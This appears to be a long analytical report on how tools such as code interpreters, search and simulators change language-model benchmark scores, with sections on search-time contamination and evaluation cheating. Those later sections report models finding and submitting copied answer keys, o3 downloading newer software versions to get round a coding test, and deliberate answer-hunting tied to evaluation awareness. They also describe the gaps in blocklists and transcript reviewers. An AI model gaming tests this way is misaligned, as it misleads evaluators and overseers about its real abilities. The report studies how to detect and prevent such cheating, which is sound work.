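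Grok 4.7 seems to have done this. It used 27 turns and looked at 20 images, with grids, reference lines, labelled pixels and dark areas separated from light ones. In the last image, it circled the printed "22" and placed the tip of the arrow on its 50 kDa line. It then answered 50–70 kDa, citing the label and the arrow. Its tools worked, but they couldn't correct its choice of what to measure, so more checks of the same kind only gave it more precise information about the wrong part of the picture.

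One task can't show that short inspections are better, and Sonnet's measurements supported its answer better than Astra's brief inspection did. But the full results show that heavy tool use doesn't guarantee a higher score. The test has 161 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if it answers correctly in all three runs. Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Artificial Analysis found that more capable models tended to make fewer calls. Grok 4.7 cost the most, at $1.77 per task, compared with $0.06 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

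Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% on all three attempts. Even with tools to enlarge and measure an image, a model may read it correctly on one attempt and misread it on the next.

All the models in VIALS-AA had tools, so the results show how models use tools but not how much the tools add. Only a no-tools run could show whether Astra could have placed spot 22 correctly at the original size.

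### Errors on easy pictures

Models also misread pictures that need no expert knowledge. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some of which include images. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answered in a single turn without tools.

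Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning also helped far less on these questions than on questions about text and symbols. This fits the blurred digit example, where the model can reason for longer but gets no new visual information. Cropping the image to each mug or letter might help more, although Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

The 73% depends on how many of the questions have images, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

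The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, so a cropping tool could add at most 4 points to that score. Their reliability has more room to improve. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts.

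## Why do tools help some models and hurt others?

On MathConstraint's puzzles, Python added 14 points to GPT-5.5's score and took 3 points off GPT-OSS-120B's. A 3-point loss could be chance, but some models lose far more when they get a tool.

We cannot explain why tools hurt some models without knowing why they help others. The gains could come from the tool's results, from the extra reading and thinking that tool calls allow, or from training in tool use.

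### Do the results matter, or only the extra turns?

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) separated the effect of a tool's results from the effect of extra turns, using a logic puzzle they could make as long as they wanted. "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.

In the puzzle, a hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a list of terms. Each term has its own switch in the row and three of 12 data positions, and it fires if the switch and all three positions hold a 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms fire. The model sees some of the terms and 32 rows with their outputs, and has to find the three positions of the next term. It could do this as follows:

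1. In each row, count how many of the known terms fire.
2. Compare the count with the output. If four known terms fire and the output is 1, the new term must have fired too, because four terms alone would give 0.
3. Collect the rows in which the new term fired, and find the positions that hold a 1 in all of them. If more than three positions remain, use the other rows to rule some out.

Each step is easy, but the number of checks grows with the number of known terms. About half of them are switched on in any row, so 32 rows need around 240 checks with 15 known terms and 4,080 with 255. A model that gets 99.8% of its checks right would get all 240 right 62% of the time, but would almost never get all 4,080 right.

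Two leading models of mid-2026 failed in about this way without tools, but not when they could run code:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors.

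Koplow and colleagues then tested whether the extra turns alone could explain such a gain, using two small Qwen3 thinking models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model first solved a puzzle with 31 known terms by running Python. The researchers kept the whole history, including the working program and its output. They gave the model new rows for the next term, said it could no longer run code, and let it revise its first answer up to three times.

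Accuracy fell to nearly zero. Across 500 trials, the smaller model was right 0.2% of the time on its first attempt and never on its last, while the larger one was right 0.4% of the time on both. Guessing would score about 0.5%, because there are 220 possible sets of three positions. Extra turns and a correct program didn't help these models when they couldn't run the program.

Extra turns helped when each one brought a new result. On puzzles with 127 known terms, the larger model often needed only one tool call, but the smaller one had to run its program, read the result and correct the code several times. The gain also didn't require much more text. On puzzles with 31 known terms, tools increased total token use by at most about 35%, and the larger model often used fewer tokens with tools than without.

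This is strong evidence that tool results themselves can produce a large gain. But the puzzle is close to a best case for tools, because almost all of its difficulty is long calculation. Extra turns might matter more when a model needs to reconsider how it interpreted the question.

### Tools and thinking at the same cost

Anthropic's comparison of runs at equal cost is also relevant to whether extra computation explains a gain. The company ran Claude Opus 5 on BenchCAD's industrial parts and Chartography's charts at several reasoning-effort settings, with and without tools, and plotted scores against cost.

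On both tests, thinking with tools scored higher than thinking alone, even when it cost no more. If tools helped only by making the model do more work, runs with and without them should have scored about the same at equal cost.

More reasoning effort raised BenchCAD scores most when the model could look at the part it had built. Opus 5's lead over Claude Mythos 5 on that test was largest at high effort with tools, but Mythos 5 scored slightly higher without tools.

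Anthropic concludes that tools are generally a more cost-effective use of computing power than thinking alone. These two tests are limited evidence for such a general claim, because both reward exact measurement or visual checking. On GDP.pdf's professional documents, tools added only 2.1 points to Opus 5's score at maximum effort, so the extra cost would be harder to justify.

### Some models use tools better than others

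More searching helps a model only if it can use what it finds, so models can get very different results from the same tools and the same amount of text. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher on it than Claude Opus 4.5 at the same average number of tokens, according to Anthropic. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved both models' scores, but an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't benefit from a higher limit.

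Larger models may also gain more from tools. Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on ReasonZoo's nine kinds of task. The last column shows the change in the physics score alone:

| Model | No tools (%) | Function calling (%) | Tool gain (points) | Physics gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 41.0 | 3.4 | −4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4 | 47.3 | 4.9 | −10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.8 | 61.0 | 15.2 | −9 |

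The benefit may grow with model size, as the researchers conclude, but part of the largest model's 15-point gain could be recovery from oddly low scores without tools. On Boolean logic, for example, it got 54.8% without tools, while the smallest model got 73.7%.

All three models did worse on physics with tools, even though they improved overall. The physics questions were mechanics problems about collisions, springs and friction. The hard part of these is often choosing the right equation, which Python can't do for the model.

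The losses were larger with Program of Thoughts, where the model never reviews the program's output, than with function calling. The largest model lost 17 points on physics with Program of Thoughts and 9 with function calling, and the two smaller models also lost more with Program of Thoughts. Reading the result before answering probably let the models catch some of their mistakes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training in tool use, because the models also differ in size, knowledge or general ability. To measure that effect, a developer would have to test the same model before and after the training, both with and without tools.

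### Short programs for long calculations

Researchers often use the term "tool-integrated reasoning" for the combination of thinking and tool calls. Koplow and colleagues informally set out the theoretical case for it, which is that a model with an interpreter only has to describe a calculation instead of carrying it out in words.

Suppose that a method takes $T$ steps, that writing out each step takes $c$ tokens, and that the model can write at most $B$ tokens. Without tools, it can finish only if

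$$cT \le B.$$

With an interpreter, it writes a program of $\ell$ tokens and reads a result of $r$ tokens, so it needs only

$$\ell + r \le B.$$

A model that can run a program can carry out many steps using few tokens, as long as the program and its result stay short. Trying 90,000 possible factors in words, at 20 tokens each, would take 1.8 million tokens, while a program that tries them all might take 50.

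Errors add to the difference. If a model gets each written step right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and errors are independent, it gets all the steps right with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T,$$

which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The chance of writing a correct program may hardly change, because the same loop can run ten times or ten million times. On a long enough problem, the score without tools should therefore fall to the level of guessing, while the score with tools stays close to the chance of writing the program correctly. The results on the logic puzzle look very much like this.

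The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The problem has no shortcut that the model can find.** A good proof or a clever pattern can replace millions of steps, as it did when DeepSeek V4 Flash arranged the numbers 0 to 10 without searching.
- **The model can state the problem exactly in code.** This is easy for a Sudoku and much harder for a question about whether a company should settle a lawsuit.
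- **The model can write a correct program, or correct a faulty one.** If it misunderstands the problem, faster calculation won't help.
- **The program finishes within its time and memory limits, and the model can read the result.** Some searches are too long even for a computer.

The argument is about practical limits, because a model that could write unlimited text without errors could carry out the same steps in words. It doesn't cover web search, which supplies facts instead of computation.

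### When a model runs out of steps

A tool can work perfectly and still lower a model's score if the model doesn't finish the task. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, each with four options. PHREEQC is a simulator that geochemists use to calculate, for example, whether a mineral will form in groundwater. The correct answer to each question comes from a simulation.

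With tools, a model had 24 steps to write an input file, run the simulator, find the relevant number in the output and save its answer to a file. The output could exceed 800,000 characters, so the researchers tried two interfaces. One returned a table of contents, from which the model could request sections. The other put the output directly into the model's context, cutting the middle out of anything longer than 100,000 characters.

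| Model | Immediate answer (%) | Written reasoning (%) | Simulator, contents (%) | Simulator, direct output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

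Even with the table of contents, the simulator raised each of the first five models' scores by 15 to 41.5 points over its better no-tools score. None of the models did very well without the simulator, given that always choosing A would have scored 31.5%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning can't replace the simulator. The evidence is thin for some models because they wrote little for reasoning models. GPT-5.4 wrote only about 280 tokens per question when told to reason, and Sonnet 4.6 about 1,100. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a better test because it used about 26,000 tokens per question, including its thinking, and still scored only 40.5%.

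With the simulator and the table of contents, Gemini's score fell to 23.5%. It rarely gave a wrong answer, but it often failed to give one at all:

| Outcome for Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Contents | Direct output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 47 | 94 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 8 |
| Answer in an unreadable format | 32 | 41 |
| Ran out of steps | 117 | 57 |
| Other failure | 1 | 0 |

The table of contents raised Gemini's median number of file reads per question from two, with the direct output, to nine. The extra reads used up its steps. When it submitted a readable answer, it was right 94% of the time with the table of contents and 92% with the direct output. The questions it finished may have been easier than the rest, so a higher step limit wouldn't necessarily have produced 94% overall.

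Changing how the output reached Gemini doubled its score and turned a 17-point loss into a 6.5-point gain. Gemini still gave no usable answer to 98 of the 200 questions.

The table of contents also seems to have hurt GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which scored 9.5 and 7.5 points lower with it than with the direct output. Both models stayed below their direct-output scores in three more runs with the table of contents. With this kind of interface, a weaker model can run out of steps while still searching through files. The three strongest models did at least as well with the table of contents and had 11% to 57% less text to read.

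### Did the simulator spoil good answers?

With the table of contents, the first five models also got 10 to 32 questions wrong that they had answered correctly without tools. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that tools always make a model lose some correct answers. But on a multiple-choice test with scores this low, many of the correct answers without tools must have been lucky guesses.

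One way to check whether a model's correct answers without tools were mostly luck is to see how it does on those same questions with the simulator. If they were mostly luck, its score with the simulator should be about the same on those questions as on the whole test.

| Model | Correct with simulator, all questions (%) | Correct with simulator, questions it got right without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
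| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0 | 59.0 |

With tools, every model except GPT-5.4 scored about the same on questions it had answered correctly without them as on questions it had missed. GPT-5.4 did somewhat worse on the questions it had answered correctly. Being right without tools therefore barely predicted whether a model would be right with them, so most of the answers that went from right to wrong are weak evidence that the simulator disrupted sound reasoning.

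Experts who reviewed the models' failures with the simulator found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 often confidently set up the wrong simulation, or didn't use the right number when it was in the output. Opus 4.6 made subtler errors, such as leaving out a setting for electrical charge, and sometimes kept retrying a simulation until it ran out of steps.

### When search makes an answer worse

Search can also hurt by changing what a model writes. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 1,100 realistic questions and a list of grading criteria for each. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can lose marks for errors or irrelevant material.

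The researchers tested five models of 2025 with search off and on, using the 300 hardest finance questions and the 250 hardest legal ones. These are the scores as percentages:

| Model | Finance, off | Finance, on | Change | Legal, off | Legal, on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.6 | 20.7 | −5.9 | 29.7 | 25.5 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.3 | 29.0 | −3.3 | 29.4 | 28.1 | −1.3 |
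| GPT-5 | 39.4 | 38.2 | −1.2 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 33.6 | 34.7 | 1.1 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31.4 | 33.3 | 1.9 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 4.9 |

Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's results show no clear effect. Gemini's losses and the gains on legal tasks for o3 and Grok are more likely to be real.

Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying too much on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer. The experts wrote questions that a model could answer by reasoning alone. A client deciding whether to go to court needs advice that applies the law to the facts, and a summary of several web pages may not provide it. Search results can also lead a model to discuss rules that don't apply. One grading criterion, for example, deducts points for bringing up an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

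Giving o3, GPT-5 and Grok a code interpreter as well as search changed their scores by less than a point. These questions evidently involved little worth calculating.

Thinking can also lower search scores. Anthropic ran BrowseComp with Claude Opus 4.6's thinking turned off because the model scored higher that way, but doesn't give the size of the difference or explain it. A shortage of tokens is an unlikely reason, since the model could use up to ten million and needed fewer for most questions. Thinking may instead have filled the context sooner. The harness summarised earlier work whenever the text reached 50,000 tokens, so more thinking would have meant more summaries and more chances to lose a useful detail.

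This does not hold for all browsing tests. Anthropic left thinking on for DeepSearchQA, another test of difficult web research, and Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models compared.

### How tool calls go wrong

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, with a calculator and a restricted Python interpreter, and classified the tool failures. Some models, including MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B, improved greatly with the tools. Most of Qwen's thinking models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models barely changed, and several others got significantly worse.

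For 31 model set-ups, the researchers looked at the answers that were right without tools and wrong with them. Adding up their figures gives 4,985 lost answers:

| What happened with tools | Lost answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model never called a tool | 2,046 | 41 |
| It used a tool but reached a wrong answer | 1,629 | 33 |
| The grader couldn't read the answer's format | 584 | 12 |
| It got a wrong result, then submitted a different wrong answer | 280 | 6 |
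| Its tool calls were faulty or imaginary | 249 | 5 |
| It made at least five calls and was still wrong | 143 | 3 |
| It got the correct result but submitted something else | 54 | 1 |

In the largest group, the model never called the tool, so the tool's results can't have caused the errors. The tool descriptions in the prompt may have changed how the model approached the problem. But many of these losses are probably due to chance, since each model took the test only once in each condition, and even a second run without tools would have changed some right answers to wrong ones. The table also leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right.

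Weaker models account for most of the total, and the typical failure varies from model to model:

- **Unreadable answers.** GLM-4.7 lost 219 answers, 102 of them because of formatting. Clearer instructions or a more flexible grader might recover many of these.
- **Repeated futile calls.** Trinity Nano, a very small model, made five or more calls in 48 of its 107 losses.
- **Ignoring a correct result.** Gemini 3 Pro lost only 44 answers, but in 13 of those cases it received the right result and submitted a different one. Warner and colleagues suspect overconfidence.
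- **Using the tool incorrectly.** The version of Qwen3-30B without thinking lost 185 answers, more than half of them after using a tool and reaching a wrong answer. The thinking version, tested at the same numerical precision, lost 68.

Training that makes a model better at a subject can evidently make it worse at using software that would help with that subject. Baichuan M3, a Qwen3 thinking model that its developer trained further in medicine, called no tool in 74 of its 77 losses. Warner and colleagues think it lost the ability to call tools during that training.

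The harness may also have caused some failures. GPT-5.1 and the GPT-OSS models ran through an older interface that may have dropped their reasoning between calls. If so, the models processed each tool result without the reasoning that had led to the tool call.

### When to expect a gain

A tool raises a model's score on a group of questions only if the model succeeds with the tool more often than it would without it. Let $p_0$ be its score without tools, $f$ the share of questions on which it finishes with a readable answer, and $r$ the share of those answers that are right. If it tries to use the tool on every question, the condition for a gain is

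$$f \times r > p_0.$$

Gemini's results with the chemistry simulator show how much a score can depend on finishing. With the table of contents, $f$ was 0.25 and $r$ was 0.94, so it scored 23.5%, well below the 40.5% it reached by reasoning alone. With the direct output, $f$ rose to 0.51 while $r$ hardly changed, and its score of 47% was higher than with reasoning alone.

A gain is therefore most likely under these conditions:

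- **The tool supplies what the model lacks.** This could be a long exact calculation, a missing fact or a closer view of an image. If the difficulty lies in judgment or interpretation, $r$ may be no higher than $p_0$.
- **The model can tell when it needs the tool and knows what to ask for.** It has to set up the right calculation, search for the right thing or crop the right part of the picture.
- **The harness gives it enough room to finish.** The limits on steps, time and text have to suit the task, and the tool's output has to be easy for that particular model to read.
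- **The model uses the result properly.** It should accept a correct calculation, question a doubtful source and submit its answer in the required format.

The better a model scores without a tool, the better it must score with the tool to benefit. If a model gets 90% of questions right with a tool, the tool adds 30 points when its score without tools is 60%, but lowers the score by 5 points when that score is 95%. A strong model can avoid the loss by answering directly when it is likely to be right and calling the tool only for the rest. To do this, it has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. GPT-5.1 gave some wrong answers on MedCalc-Bench without calling a tool, which suggests that even capable models sometimes fail to identify them.

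## How much of a search-assisted score comes from finding the answer online?

A model with search can get a test question right by finding facts that help it solve the question, or by finding the question itself with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, call the second route search-time contamination. This can happen because researchers publish most tests for others to use, and people then copy the questions to other sites, quote them in papers and discuss them on forums.

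Finding benchmark answers online inflates the tool gain in a way that memorising them in training does not. Suppose a model scores 50% without tools and 56% when it searches without finding copied answers. If it also finds copied answers to another 5% of the questions, all of which it would otherwise miss, its with-tools score rises to 61% and the gain grows from 6 points to 11. If it had memorised those answers in training instead, it would score 55% without tools and 61% with them, and the gain would still be 6 points.

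Using a test newer than the model rules out contamination in training, but a model can still find the answers during the test, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out.

### What happened when testers blocked the copies

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the science test GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They recorded the address of every page that the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. These are the shares of questions on which each agent retrieved a copy (in %):

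| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

On one HLE question, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and submitted the copy's answer.

An agent might have answered many of these questions correctly anyway. To find out, the researchers ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. The effect on the whole score is

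$$I = c\,(a_1 - a_0),$$

where $c$ is the share of questions with a copied answer, $a_1$ is the accuracy on those questions when the model can reach the copy, and $a_0$ is the accuracy on the same questions when it can't. For HLE, that gives roughly 0.034 × 15, or half a point.

The true figure could be higher, because the researchers looked for copies on only one site. Their method could also produce false positives, because it flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which would include a dataset with "athletes" in its address.

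To check for copies elsewhere, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages published before each test came out. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but stayed well above the scores without search, so much of the gain didn't depend on anything published after the test. The fall is harder to interpret because the date limit also removed useful new research and may have let through pages with no recorded date.

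At the time, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that those companies' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, improving a page reader could also give a model access to more answer keys.

### Older exams have more copies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later checked the content of retrieved pages, not just their addresses. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, they ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, with and without search, then had another model read the retrieved pages and judge whether they gave away the answer.

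| Test | Questions | Answer found online (%) | No search (%) | With search (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 14.9 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 2.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.3 |
| HLE, medical | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 12.2 |

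Each copied answer can add at most one correct answer to the score, so the copies the researchers detected can account for at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points gained on MedXpertQA and 2 of the 9.4 points gained on the HLE questions. They could account for the whole gain on MedQA, Medbullets and the MMLU questions.

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which revision sites reproduce widely. The agent scored 95% on questions with a copied answer and 85% on the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, copying added about 2.5 points. If the agent would otherwise have scored 72.5% on the copied questions, matching its score on the whole test without search, copying added about 5.4 points. Under either assumption, most of the 14.9-point gain came from something other than copying.

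Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4 points. That figure appears to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions whose search results included no suspicious web addresses. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the researchers found copied answers to only three of the 149 questions. The 4-point estimate is probably too high, unless their detector missed several copies. On Medbullets, it caught 83.3% of the cases that human annotators identified.

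A model can also find many copied answers and gain little from them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it would have got nearly all of those questions right anyway. Finding many copied answers is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't show how much lower the score should be.

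### When a model finds the test itself

Some models come across the test while working on an ordinary task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, runs different models on the same tests with a shared harness and publishes the full logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. By October 2026, the collection had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

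Kapoor and colleagues used AI models to review 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the reference answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

Models that found the answer didn't always use it. The conference version, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset and carried on without it. In another run, the same model noted that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. GPT-4.1 found an answer in a summary of a paper, decided not to use it and went on with the task. Counting every such discovery as cheating would overstate the problem.

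The count of eight could also be too low. People checked samples of the AI reviewer's judgments and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, but the published checks covered other behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. Checking flagged cases also can't reveal the ones the reviewer missed.

A model that recognises a test can search for the answer key on purpose. Anthropic connects its corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. BrowseComp's questions are unusually contrived, which may make the test easier to recognise. Deliberate searching is harder to block than chance discovery because the model can keep looking until it finds a copy the testers don't know about.

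### How Anthropic filters out copied answers

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on HLE with search, it used four steps to keep copied answers out of the score:

1. The search and page-reading tools refused any page whose address matched a blocklist of 27 patterns. The list covered all of Hugging Face, the exam's own site, several homework-help sites, the original HLE paper, and individual blog and forum posts.
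2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flagged those in which the model seemed to have taken an answer from a page discussing the exam.
3. People read each flagged transcript.
4. If they confirmed the problem, Anthropic counted the answer as wrong, even if it matched the answer key.

The blocklist stops only pages that match its entries. For example, it catches any address containing "last-exam", but not a page on an unlisted site where the name appears as "humanityslastexam". It also blocks some legitimate sources, such as Hugging Face's documentation, which could help with a question about machine learning.

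A blocklist in the search tool also doesn't help if the model can reach the web another way. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 used terminal commands to download newer versions of the software it was supposed to fix. Testers can prevent this by blocking sites for the whole container.

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%, because an improved detector had flagged three more cases. Three answers out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points. Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in March:

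| Model on BrowseComp | New cases | Old score (%) | New score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 74.72 | 74.01 |

These corrections are small compared with most gains from search. After publishing the scores, Anthropic went back to look for cases the first detector had missed, and found some.

These results don't show how many cases both detectors missed. An AI reviewer might overlook a forum post that gives the answer without naming the exam, and an improved version might overlook it for the same reason. Still, a large error would require many misses. Each point added to an HLE score would require 25 undetected copied answers, so a gain as large as Claude Opus 5's 8.4 points would require 210. Testers could estimate the number of misses by planting copied answers in some transcripts and counting how many the reviewer detects.

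Counting every confirmed case as wrong can lower the score too far, because the model might have solved the question without the leaked answer. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, using several copies of a model that shared the work. It blocked the leaked pages and reran 11 flagged questions for each model. Opus 4.6 still got 8 right, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 got 5 right. Rerunning the questions is fairer than failing them automatically, if the new run has no access to the answers.

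### Making the reviewer better

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a reviewer that looks for known kinds of cheating on each test. The reviewer also has an "other" category and a separate flag for unintended solutions, so it may catch methods that nobody listed.

CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the results and tighten the rules. It found that the reviewers were more reliable when they could see the intended solution and examples of acceptable behaviour. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI combines the judgments of several AI models, which reduces occasional mistakes by any one of them but helps less with mistakes they all tend to make.

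A text search can supplement the AI reviewers. Han and colleagues recommend checking whether any retrieved page contains the exact wording of a test question. This catches a word-for-word copy on any site, but not a paraphrase or translation.

Few testers describe such controls in enough detail for a reader to judge them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined 21 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations in which the model had some way of obtaining answers during the test. Eight mentioned controls against this, and only one described them fully. The exact counts are uncertain because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed on this item.

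The creators of a test can't solve this problem for everyone who uses it, because whether the questions are compromised in a given run depends on the model, its tools and what is online that day. Angulo and colleagues therefore want each published score to come with a record of network access, transcript review and any checks for a breach of the container.

### Private questions, new questions and offline collections

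Keeping the questions private prevents people from posting copies, but also makes mistakes in the answer key harder for outsiders to find. A password or registration form gives weaker protection. HLE and GPQA required users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues still found open copies that other people had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the marker text meant to help developers keep the questions out of training data.

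Private questions can also be based on public sources. If an expert writes a question about a patient from a published case report, a model with search may find the report. That would defeat a test of diagnosis, but finding the report could be the skill that a test of literature search is meant to measure.

New questions have no copies online at first. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) built questions from facts that had changed after a model's training ended, so the model could not have memorised the new answers. But a model with search can look those facts up, so such questions would mainly test how well it searches. New questions also lose their advantage over time once they are public. Programs that generate new puzzles, like the one behind BeyondBench, avoid both problems, but they can't easily generate new questions about history or anatomy.

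Testers can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of pages. Every model then searches the same material, and testers can remove known copies before the test. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach, but their results show that the collection needs checking. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no copied answers to any of 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it found them for 78%.

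A fixed collection also makes the test less realistic. It may leave out a page that a good researcher would have found, and it removes much of the difficulty of searching a web full of irrelevant and unreliable pages. This makes it a poor measure of how well models find evidence, though it works well for comparing how they use it.

### When is looking something up legitimate?

A model that answers HLE's question about hummingbird tendons by finding the number in an anatomy paper has done what a human expert might do. If it finds the number in a copy of the exam, it has learned nothing that would help it answer another question about hummingbirds. One useful check is whether the page would exist if nobody had written the test, which is true of the anatomy paper but not of the copied exam.

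This check misses some cases. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are old, and the software's developers have since published fixes. Those fixes would exist even without the benchmark, but copying one still defeats the benchmark's purpose, because a programmer facing a new bug has no later version of the software to consult. CAISI therefore asks whether the information would be available in the situation the benchmark is meant to imitate.

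*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that this kind of copying produced a successful answer in at least 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs. All the cases came from o3, on two of 498 tasks. Failed attempts to cheat in other ways were much more common across CAISI's tests.

CAISI had given the models internet access so they could install the software packages they needed. The test's documentation didn't specify a standard set-up, so CAISI learned only later, from other testers' transcripts, that they had been running the same test offline. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline.

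For tests that need the web, CAISI recommends stating in the prompt what a model may look up. Breaking a clear rule is a failure to follow instructions, but a model that exploits a vague rule may have interpreted it differently from the tester. The tester still has to check the transcripts, because a model that ignores the rule could otherwise outscore one that obeys it.

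## How do tools change estimates of dangerous capability?

Developers and governments test how well models can help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and they compare the results with thresholds that determine which safeguards a model needs. A model tested without the tools it will have in use may seem safer than it is. For example, testers can cut off the web to stop a model from copying benchmark answers, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave web access on.

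Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5% on MathConstraint's puzzles without Python and 70.5% with it. If those puzzles measured a dangerous skill and the threshold for calling a model dangerous were 50%, a tester who withheld Python would have judged the model safe.

To estimate danger, a tester looks for the highest score that a determined user could get from any combination of tools, prompts, time and repeated attempts, so two matched runs, one with tools and one without, are not enough.

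### Drawing out the best performance

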